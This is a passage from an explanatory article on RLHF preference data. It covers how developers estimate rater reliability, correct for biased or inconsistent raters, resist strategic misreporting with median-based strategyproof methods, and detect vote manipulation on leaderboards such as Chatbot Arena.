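where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice beforehand. If the scores are level, P is 0.5 for everyone, and a rater with β_s = 2 has four times as much influence as one with β_s = 0.5. Suppose the more reliable rater picks A and the other picks B. With equal parameters the scores would stay level, but with these parameters training leaves A about 0.86 points ahead. A rater with β_s = 0 has no influence at all.

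A developer can estimate these parameters and the scores together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this by alternating between the two, much as Dawid and Skene did. Their parameter runs from −1 to 1, which allows for workers who tend to pick the worse output. In each round, a worker's parameter rises if the outputs they chose have higher current estimated scores than the ones they rejected. Shejole and colleagues report that the method works well even with many random or hostile workers. An earlier method, Crowd-BT, needed some comparisons with known answers to get started.

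If one rater picks answer A 73 percent of the time and another picks it 88 percent of the time, the second has twice the rationality parameter of the first, whatever the true difference between the answers. *Relatively Rational* (2024) shows that such ratios can be found without calibration data, provided that the raters share the same values. The parameters' overall level and sign remain unknown, as they do for a single rater. To settle the sign, the developer still has to assume that most raters tend to pick the better output.

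The condition that raters share the same values is hard to meet. If nine raters like short answers and one likes detail, that rater will get a low or negative parameter even if they make no mistakes.

### Reliability that changes with the question

A single parameter per rater is also too simple, since a nurse may be a good judge of medical answers and a poor judge of computer code. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) makes this point about training methods that treat all feedback as equally reliable. One remedy is a separate parameter for each rater on each topic, but each parameter is then estimated from fewer choices.

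Another approach is to estimate the reliability of each comparison. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's judgement should match their true preferences, given what they are likely to know. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

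Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object to lowering the weight of a whole comparison because it is difficult. This also discards the choices of people who got it right. Their method has an AI judge estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the particular choice, and sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

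where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 10 percent chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90 percent chance gets 0.02.

A famous question about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice, illustrates how consistency affects a rater's β. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Raters who avoid this mistake keep a high β, and those who make it get a low one.

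Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger such biases. They simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the AI gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7 percent, while training with β set for each choice raised it to 67.6 percent.

Setting the fixed β to 0.1 or 1 made no difference, because lowering everyone's β equally still leaves three biased choices against one sound one. But if the biased choices have a β of 0.1 and the sound one has 0.9, the sound choice has more influence than the three biased ones combined.

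The improvement therefore depends on how well the AI judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85 percent of the time, the method improved results by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55 percent of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where the judge's verdicts were usually wrong, and reversed them. The method thus still needed a small set of labelled examples, and the test included no real raters. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

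### Expertise and rating scales

*REALM*, a 2026 method for data in which raters assign each item to a category, estimates reliability while the AI itself learns the task. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat every label as a mixture of knowledge and guessing. If e is a rater's expertise, K the number of categories and P the probability that the AI currently gives to a label, the rater assigns that label with probability

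$$e\,P + \frac{1 - e}{K}$$

Suppose there are four categories, and the AI gives a 20 percent probability to the label that a rater chose. If the rater's expertise is 0.9, the probability that the label reflects knowledge rather than a guess is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.025), or 88 percent. If the rater's expertise is 0.1, the probability is only 8 percent, and the label has little effect on training. Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each item, but REALM can work with one, because the AI links each rater's labels to similar items that other people labelled.

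The researchers tested REALM on three sets of real labels from crowd workers whose quality varied widely. It was more accurate than the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one comparison, an AI learned to recognise personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions from one label per comment, and its accuracy was 92.4 percent with REALM and 84.7 percent with ordinary training. The researchers had widened the differences between workers by selecting those who agreed most and least with the known answers. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

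REALM is harder to apply to preference comparisons, which usually offer two options. A random guess between two options is right half the time, so it is hard to tell knowledge from guessing. In one simulation with two options, the best rater was right 90 percent of the time, but REALM estimated that rater's expertise at only 0.28, though it still ranked them first.

Raters can also agree about which answers are good but use a rating scale differently. One person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting each rater's scores to the reward model's scores with a slope and an offset. The slope measures how much the rater spreads out their scores, and the offset how generous they are. To avoid reading too much into a few ratings, PEBS moves each estimate towards the average rater's. It keeps a share

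$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

of the rater's difference from the average, where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose a new rater's few scores suggest that they are 20 points more generous than average. With τ² at 100 and V at 300, w is 0.25, so PEBS treats them as 5 points more generous. After many more ratings, V might fall to 25, and the correction would grow to 16 points.

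On PRISM, a public dataset with ratings from people in 75 countries, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's score from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.58 percent. It rarely changes which of two outputs a rater is predicted to prefer, because stretching and shifting a scale preserves the order of the scores. In Raj's test, the accuracy of predicted choices was 68.34 percent with and without the correction. PEBS can stop a generous rater from distorting an average, but it can't correct a rater who prefers the wrong answer.

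It also made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of raters. Those with few ratings move furthest towards the average. Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities if their unusual scores matter to a decision.

The methods differ in what they learn from the data and what they take for granted:

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Each rater's pattern of errors | Raters make errors independently |
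| Shejole and colleagues | Each rater's rationality parameter | Raters share the same values |
| Horter and colleagues | The chance that a bias affected a choice | An AI judge can recognise the bias |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Each rater's expertise | Uninformed labels are random guesses |
| Raj | Each rater's use of the rating scale | The shared reward model ranks outputs correctly |

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

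A developer can also check whether each rater's judgments are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on, as survey researchers have known for decades. Choice blindness also suggests this.

One person in the PRISM data rated identical exchanges 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In each, the user wrote "Hello" and the AI greeted them back. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced to someone on one occasion and evasive on another.

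In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

Raters with above-average inconsistency were also more lenient, rating requests about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. For 18.6 percent of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

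This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the stricter verdicts are right. People who rate most requests near the top of the scale have less room to contradict themselves, and someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency leads to better reward models. They found no rater characteristics, such as age or politics, that would let a developer screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

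Checks for self-consistency also miss a steady misreading of the task. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "comforting" may each answer consistently. Their disagreement calls for clearer instructions, because removing either rater would only hide the problem.

### When the rater's state changes

A reliable rater may judge differently after hours of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish a change in the rater's state, such as strain that builds over weeks, from its effect on the rater's recorded choices. Fatigue doesn't harm the data if the rater's choices stay the same. If the choices change, the reward model learns an average over the states in which people worked.

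Suppose rested raters prefer a soothing answer to a more measured one 40 percent of the time, while strained raters prefer it 70 percent of the time. If half the choices come from strained raters, the soothing answer wins 55 percent of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.2 points higher than the measured one. This can happen even if every rater is careful. Raters under the same strain would agree with one another, and a rater retested in the same week would probably make the same choice, so checking for agreement or consistency would not reveal the shift.

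Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways psychological strain on raters could affect preference data. Raters may find the outputs they compare distressing, or the same workers may move between comparing outputs and screening harmful content. Most public evidence of strain comes from screening work. Datasets rarely record what a rater saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks, so the paper proposes auditing the finished models by measuring features such as how quickly and strongly an answer validates the user's feelings. Such an audit could support the hypothesis, but many other parts of training also affect a model's tone. Records of working conditions, or comparisons repeated after raters have rested, would give more direct evidence.

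### When the informed rater is in the minority

All these estimates of reliability work poorly when most raters share a mistake. Suppose five raters compare ten pairs of answers about medicines. In four of the pairs, the more confident answer misreports a clinical trial. One rater, Dana, checks the trials and rejects that answer each time, while the other four don't check and prefer it. All five agree on the remaining six pairs.

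Dawid and Skene's method starts with the majority's verdicts, so the four unchecked raters begin with perfect scores and Dana with 60 percent. Dana's vote then carries odds of only 1.5 to 1, and further rounds confirm the mistake. The method could vindicate Ana because Ben's and Cal's errors were unrelated, but here the same confident tone misleads four raters at once, and the method counts their agreement as evidence of knowledge.

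Estimating a rationality parameter has the same result, because Dana keeps choosing outputs with low scores. Estimating a separate parameter for each topic makes it worse, because Dana's may stay high on other subjects but would be low on medicine, where Dana took the most care.

In simulations, REALM identified a single good rater among several bad ones. With one rater right 90 percent of the time and nine right 10 percent of the time, it beat ordinary training by 32.3 percentage points on one set of questions. But the bad raters' errors were spread at random over the wrong answers. An AI would learn a preference for confident answers much more easily than it would learn random errors, and might then treat the raters who share that preference as the experts.

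### The surprisingly popular answer

Dana, who has checked a trial that most people don't read, can expect to be outvoted, while the others probably expect most people to agree with them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this difference to find the correct answer when the majority is wrong. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

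One example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. The right answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

The same rule could apply to the medicine example. Suppose raters judge whether an AI's answer reports a trial accurately. They know that 90 percent of raters would call the answer accurate if it were, and that 60 percent would even if it weren't, because many errors are hard to spot. Before they look, they think the answer is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate.

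A rater who judges the answer accurate should put the chance that it is accurate at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent, and so expect 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent of raters to call it accurate. A rater who judges it inaccurate should put that chance at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20 percent, and expect 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 percent to call it accurate.

| | If the answer is accurate | If it misreports the trial |
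|---|---|---|
| Raters who call it accurate | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction | 77% | 73% |
| Majority verdict | Accurate | Accurate |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Accurate | Inaccurate |

The rule works because nobody is sure which case is real, so everyone predicts a share between 60 and 90 percent. The actual share is at one end of that range, and comparing it with the average prediction shows which end.

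Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues describe two questions on which ideal reasoners would split two to one in favour of "yes", with the same levels of confidence on each side, but the right answer is "no" to one and "yes" to the other. They prove that votes and confidence alone can't identify the right answer in such cases.

They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the votes would split fairly evenly. Majority voting did especially badly on expensive art. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a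 majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Most people knew that expensive works are rare and guessed low, and majority voting counted this shared knowledge once for each vote.

The proof for questions with two answers depends on several conditions:

- There are enough raters for the vote shares to be reliable.
- Raters vote for the answer they find more likely, and some of them vote for the wrong one.
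- They understand how people would vote in each case, and draw sensible conclusions from their own evidence.
- They report their votes and predictions honestly.

The rule tolerates some departures from these conditions. If some raters can't predict the vote and guess an even split, they only move the result closer to the majority's answer. But a misinformed minority's answer can also be surprisingly popular. If 20 percent of raters believe a false rumour about a medicine and the rest have never heard of it, the false answer will get more votes than people predicted. The rule also can't recover a trial's findings if nobody has read the trial. Raters could also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win, although Prelec and colleagues point to payments for truthful answers as a defence.

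Preference data rarely meet the rule's practical requirements, because developers often collect one choice per pair and don't ask raters to predict what others will choose. The rule also requires a question with a right answer. If more people than expected prefer a humorous reply, that doesn't make it better. The rule is therefore most useful for occasional checks on facts, such as whether an answer reports its source correctly.

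### Why consistency doesn't reveal a stake

A rater with a personal interest can pass all the consistency checks. The shopkeeper who sells one brand of running shoe will choose answers that recommend it today, next month and under any wording of the question. A developer looking for contradictions will see a rater with a clear and stable preference.

Their accurate choices on other topics can even increase the weight of their biased ones. Suppose 5 of the shopkeeper's 100 comparisons are about running shoes, and the shopkeeper disagrees with the other raters only on those. A method that assigns one accuracy to each rater would give the shopkeeper 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1 for each vote. Two runners who are each 80 percent accurate have combined odds of 16 to 1, so the shopkeeper would outvote them on shoes.

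Estimating reliability separately for each topic would show that the shopkeeper disagrees with other raters about shoes, but not why. The shopkeeper's record on shoes would look just like Dana's on medicines, because both consistently disagree with everyone else on one subject and are reliable on the rest. Giving both less weight would lose Dana's knowledge, but trusting both would let the shopkeeper's self-interest influence the reward model. To tell them apart, a developer needs information beyond the raters' choices, such as who read the trial and who sells the shoes.

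## Raters who misreport to steer the model

A rater with a stake in the outcome, such as the shopkeeper, can also report false preferences to pull the model towards the outcome they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their choices. Ordinary RLHF gives them a reason to misreport, because it ranks outputs by Borda count, which voters can manipulate.

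Giving more facts to a rater who deliberately misreports doesn't help, since the rater already knows which answer they prefer. The alternative is a training rule under which raters gain nothing by misreporting. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design.

### When honesty is a rater's best choice

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k raters who each have their own reward function and compare n pairs of outputs. Every output has known features, such as its length or whether it recommends a brand, and a rater's value for the output is a weighted sum of those features. The trainer looks for the policy π with the highest average welfare:

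$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big(J_1(\pi) + J_2(\pi) + \dots + J_k(\pi)\big)$$

Here J_i(π) is how much rater i values the model's behaviour on average. The formula gives everyone's stake the same weight, as Harsanyi's does, and it assumes that the raters represent the people the model will serve.

An honest rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with their real weights. A strategic rater picks other weights and makes every choice as if those were real. A training method is **strategyproof** if honesty always serves a rater at least as well as any misreport would, whatever the other raters do. It is **approximately strategyproof**, or ε-strategyproof, if no misreport can gain a rater more than a small amount ε:

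$$J_i(\text{misreport}) - J_i(\text{honest}) \le \varepsilon$$

### Five raters and one score

Suppose the trainer needs a single score for how many points an answer gains by recommending the shopkeeper's brand. The model will recommend the brand if the score is positive. Four runners give scores of −2, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the shopkeeper's honest score would be 2.

| What the shopkeeper reports | Mean of the five | Median of the five |
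|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 19.4 | −0.5 |
| −5 | −1.6 | −1.0 |

If the trainer uses the mean, the shopkeeper can get the brand recommended by reporting 5. The median, or middle value, does not change however much the shopkeeper exaggerates. The shopkeeper can move it only by reporting a value below −0.5, which lowers it, the opposite of what the shopkeeper wants. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes how researchers who study where to place a shared facility use medians for the same reason, while other methods rely on payments.

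Raters can easily exaggerate in preference data. When β is 1, someone who values the recommendation at 2 points picks the answer containing it 88 percent of the time. To look like someone who values it at 5 points, the shopkeeper only has to pick that answer 99 percent of the time.

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far each value lies from the middle, so it also ignores strong preferences that are real. Suppose four raters find details about step-free access slightly tedious, at −0.5 each, and a wheelchair user values them at 5. The mean is 0.6, so the model would include the details, but the median is −0.5.

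### How one rater can ruin the result

When answers have several features, a rater can also pretend to dislike one of them. In one of the paper's examples, one rater cares only about one feature, which we can call brevity, and another cares only about a second, which we can call accuracy. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no accuracy. Honest reports give A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike accuracy as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In a similar example, a rater gains by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off rater instead of the average.

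A worse case involves a feature that nobody cares about. The table shows a version with simple numbers. Four runners each value accuracy at 1 per unit, and the shopkeeper values only brand mentions, also at 1 per unit.

| | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Emoji | Real average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 |

Exaggerating the value of brand mentions would achieve little, because B contains little of that feature. Even at a claimed 5 points per unit, it would add only 0.5 to B's total, while A's total is 40. So the shopkeeper claims to value emoji at 5 points per unit instead. The other raters have no opinion about emoji and report 0, so nothing offsets the claim, and B's total rises to 50. The shopkeeper gains a tenth of a point, and the model learns to write emoji instead of accurate answers.

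Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to show that one strategic rater can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare under an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare. This happens only if the method accepts a claim large enough to outweigh the other raters' real preferences, so a tight limit on claims would reduce the damage. Using the median instead of the average prevents the damage here, because the median value of emoji remains 0 and the median value of accuracy is 1.

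### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that complete protection can be very costly. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method has a worst case in which it reaches only about 1/k of the best possible welfare. If the best average welfare is 1, the shortfall is

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

This is a loss of half with two raters, 80 percent with five and 99 percent with a hundred. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

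The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an output. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method now picks an output for every set of rankings, so it is also a strategyproof voting rule. That leaves two possibilities:

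- **Only two outputs can ever win.** There are then cases where all the raters prefer other outputs and value both of these at almost nothing, so nearly all the welfare is lost.
- **One rater dictates.** Suppose that rater's favourite is X, with Y a close second, while the other four raters like Y best and X least. The method picks X, for an average welfare of about 0.2, although Y would have given nearly 1.

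Choosing the dictator at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of five shopkeepers most prefers an answer that recommends their own brand, but considers a neutral comparison of the brands almost as good. Whichever shopkeeper the method draws, the model recommends that shopkeeper's brand, and average welfare is about 0.2. The neutral comparison would give nearly 1, but the method never selects it because it is nobody's first choice.

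These worst cases depend on sharp disagreement among the raters. If the raters mostly agree, even a dictator's choice serves nearly everyone. A method that raters can manipulate may also do well if few of them try. The theorem still rules out a method that is both fully strategyproof and close to the best result for every possible group of raters.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method accepts a slightly weaker guarantee and a restriction on the problem. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. It works in five steps:

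1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, from that rater's choices alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. Take the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Since every weight has a margin of error, this produces a range of possible medians.
4. Value each policy by the lowest average score that any of these medians would give it.
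5. Choose the policy for which this lowest score is highest.

Steps 4 and 5 make the method cautious. In the example with one score, the median was −0.5. If each rater's value is uncertain by 0.3 points, the median lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so the model avoids recommending the brand. If the uncertainty is 0.7 points, the median lies between −1.2 and 0.2, so the recommendation might be good or bad. The method then keeps the feature at a neutral level, where misjudging the median in either direction does no harm.

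If the trainer could observe every rater's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them, and an error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one, which leaves some room for a profitable misreport. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain is

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. κ_i (kappa) is larger when rater i's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could behave. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The comparisons have to cover everything the model might be trained to do, not just its best behaviour, because a misreport could push it anywhere.

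Raters may therefore still have some incentive to exaggerate, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this does no harm. A rater's best strategy never involves claiming to dislike a feature they like, and overstating a real preference only makes an estimation error less likely to reverse the sign of that preference.

A second guarantee limits how far the result falls short of the best average welfare:

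$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

again apart from constants and logarithms. κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, unless each rater also makes many more comparisons. With 10 features, 40 raters, 1,000 comparisons each and κ* at 1, the terms are 0.5 and 4. Reducing the second term to 0.5 would take 64,000 comparisons per rater. The formula gives an upper limit, and the real loss may be much smaller, but the paper reports no experiments that would show how much.

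The first term also treats the median of many raters as close to their mean, which is reasonable when values are spread evenly around the middle but not when they are lopsided. In the earlier college admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant made an answer 1 point worse for 80 percent of students and 15 points better for the rest. The mean is +2.2 and the median is −1, and recruiting more students does not narrow the gap. Choosing answers by the median would leave out the grant, as the Borda count did.

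Both guarantees also apply only to a rater who acts alone. If the shopkeeper in the five-rater example opened two extra accounts and reported a value of 2 from each, the median of the seven values would be 0.5, and the model would recommend the brand. A developer who collects feedback from the public therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

### Whether language models meet the assumption

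The method escapes the impossibility result by requiring that the trainer be able to set the average amount of each feature to any level in its range without affecting the others. If we plot all possible policies by these averages, the points must fill a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The decision then splits into separate questions of whether to have more or less of each feature. Because each question has two sides, a median can settle it without rewarding misreports.

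Language models don't generally have this freedom. An answer can't be both as short as possible and as thorough as possible, and refusing a dangerous request makes the answer safer but less useful. The following example shows what can go wrong when three raters judge a model whose answers must be either short or thorough.

| | Value of a short answer | Value of a thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 0 |
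| Second rater | 0 | 5 |
| Third rater | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

With honest reports, the thorough answer has the higher median and wins. But if the first rater claims to value the short answer at 5, that answer's median rises to 4 and it wins instead. The first rater gains 2 points, and the three raters' total welfare falls from 8 to 6.

The trainer could remove this opportunity by using a single feature, the difference between the two values. The differences in favour of the short answer are 2, −5 and 1, so the median is 1. The short answer now wins even when the raters report honestly, and exaggerating no longer changes the result. The outcome therefore depends on how the trainer describes the outputs. The description that is safe from manipulation picks the answer with the lower total, because the median doesn't reflect how strongly the second rater prefers the long answer.

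In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a model that chooses between two options in each of many situations, and assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of features. They show that the available results form a zonotope, a symmetrical figure with flat sides that may slant. If one choice affects only length and another only tone, the figure is a rectangle. If the first choice makes an answer both shorter and less accurate, the sides slant, and the guarantees for the pessimistic median no longer apply.

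They prove that other methods are strategyproof without the rectangle. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice, since a voter facing only two options can't gain by backing the one they like less. Another, called random dictatorship, is to make each choice as a randomly selected rater would. In the worst case, when a few people feel strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. It lost only a limited share on four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. But some of the 2,387 people in the data on AI answers would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

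According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof if raters always pick the option they prefer and the training questions resemble those the model gets in use. An honest rater's choices are then already fully consistent, so the rater can't exaggerate a preference. If three of five raters prefer A, the model picks A 60 percent of the time, and a rater who switched sides would only move that figure away from their own preference. But real raters are inconsistent, and developers usually train a model towards the highest-scoring answer instead of matching the raters' split. A chatbot also chooses among a great many possible answers, so the conditions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem apply again.

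### Wrong labels and strategic ones

Other researchers treat bad feedback as a small number of wrong labels scattered among good ones. R3M, a method that Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adds a correction δ to each comparison in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \delta)}}$$

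R3M adds a penalty of λ for each point of correction, which keeps most corrections at zero. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a label favours an answer that the reward model currently scores 3 points below the other. Ordinary training gives this choice a probability of 5 percent and adjusts the scores with a gradient of 0.95. R3M sets the correction, δ, to 3, as if the two answers were level. This reduces the gradient to 0.5, so the suspicious label has no more influence than a label on an evenly matched pair.

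Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned scores approach the true ones even if someone deliberately chose the wrong labels, provided the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, a hundred wrong labels are 1 percent of 10,000 comparisons but 0.01 percent of a million. If one rater in five misreports throughout, the affected share stays the same however much data the developer collects, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

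The researchers tested R3M on three simulated robots, using labels with three kinds of error, each at three levels. It beat ordinary training in 26 of the 27 settings. With the most random labels, a one-legged hopping robot achieved 65 percent of the performance expected from training on the true reward, compared with 36 percent for ordinary training. R3M did much worse when the researchers reversed many of the labels on the clearest pairs. At the highest level of this error, none of the robots exceeded 26 percent.

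Strategic raters are harder to handle because their labels may not look wrong. Over 100 comparisons, the honest shopkeeper would pick the answer with the brand recommendation about 88 times, and the exaggerating shopkeeper about 99 times. All 11 extra choices favour the answer the shopkeeper really prefers, so even a perfect detector of wrong labels wouldn't flag any of them. Methods that weight raters by consistency would even give the exaggerating shopkeeper more influence.

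Strategic raters also adapt to the training method, whereas careless raters make the same errors whichever method the developer uses. A strategic rater who learns that the method discounts surprising labels can misreport more gradually. Deleting all of that rater's labels isn't a good solution either, because it would discard a real preference that belongs in average welfare. A strategyproof method still counts that preference but gives the rater no reason to misreport it.

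### Evidence of strategic feedback

The best evidence concerns public leaderboards, especially Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by its users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no bot protection or similar defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used a record of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that adding hundreds of votes, less than 0.1% of the total, could raise a model's rank.

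Both results come from offline simulations, so they show that the rankings were vulnerable but not that anyone had exploited the weakness. The first study included work with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, which it estimates make an attack substantially more expensive. The second study tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

Some people have a financial motive to misreport. Raab (2025) reported in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* that trading on AI prediction markets had reached about $20 million that August. Polymarket's *Which AI Model Will Top the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard on June 27?* settled bets by Chatbot Arena's ranking, so a voter on that site could also bet on the result. But a motive is weak evidence that anyone acted on it.

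More direct evidence comes from robotics. In June 2026, Pertsch, in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" on that benchmark and said its maintainers had taken steps to protect it. But a distorted ranking doesn't necessarily mean raters misreported, because AI companies can also influence results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) attributed distortions on Chatbot Arena to companies that privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best scores. It did not investigate dishonest voting. Arena, which runs the site, replied that 50 such tests would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. An 11-point advantage means winning about 51.6 percent of comparisons against an equally good model.

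None of these cases shows a rater steering a trained model. A ranking is also easier to move than a model's behaviour, since a few votes can reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. But Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on Chatbot Arena votes, and a reward model trained this way would also learn from any votes people had cast to win a bet.

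## Paying raters for careful and truthful answers

Most paid raters don't care which running shoe a model recommends, but they do want to earn a reasonable amount for their time, and that interest can also distort preference data. Suppose a developer pays 50 cents per comparison. A rater who spends three minutes reading both answers and checking a source earns $10 an hour, while one who clicks on an answer after 20 seconds earns $90. The developer gets the same kind of data entry from both.

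Strategyproof training rules, which involve no payments, don't solve this problem, because the hurried rater never formed a preference that could be misreported. A developer who wants careful answers has to make sure raters earn more by being careful than by rushing.

### Haste and borrowed answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite earlier findings that many preference datasets have noise rates above 20 percent. They attribute poor work partly to exhaustion and lack of expertise, so not all of this noise comes from raters trying to save effort.

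Raters can also let an AI do the job. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which up to 40 percent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, used language models to write summaries. That figure is old and comes from a writing task. AI use is harder to detect when raters choose between two answers, because a click leaves no text for an AI-writing detector to check.

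Some employers supply the AI's answer themselves and ask people to review it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people, who labelled more than 7,000 items. The AI's suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's. Testing AI models against these labels raised the models' scores in some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. So even raters who try to answer honestly can pass on an AI's opinion.

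### Gold questions

The most common check is to mix in comparisons whose answers the developer already knows, called gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays every rater a base amount, plus a bonus for passing a test of these questions.

Suppose a rater reads some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On gold questions, careful reading always gives the right answer and a coin flip gives it half the time. To earn the bonus, the rater must answer 90 percent of the gold questions correctly.

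| Share of comparisons read carefully | Chance of the bonus with 20 gold questions | With 200 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 92% | over 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

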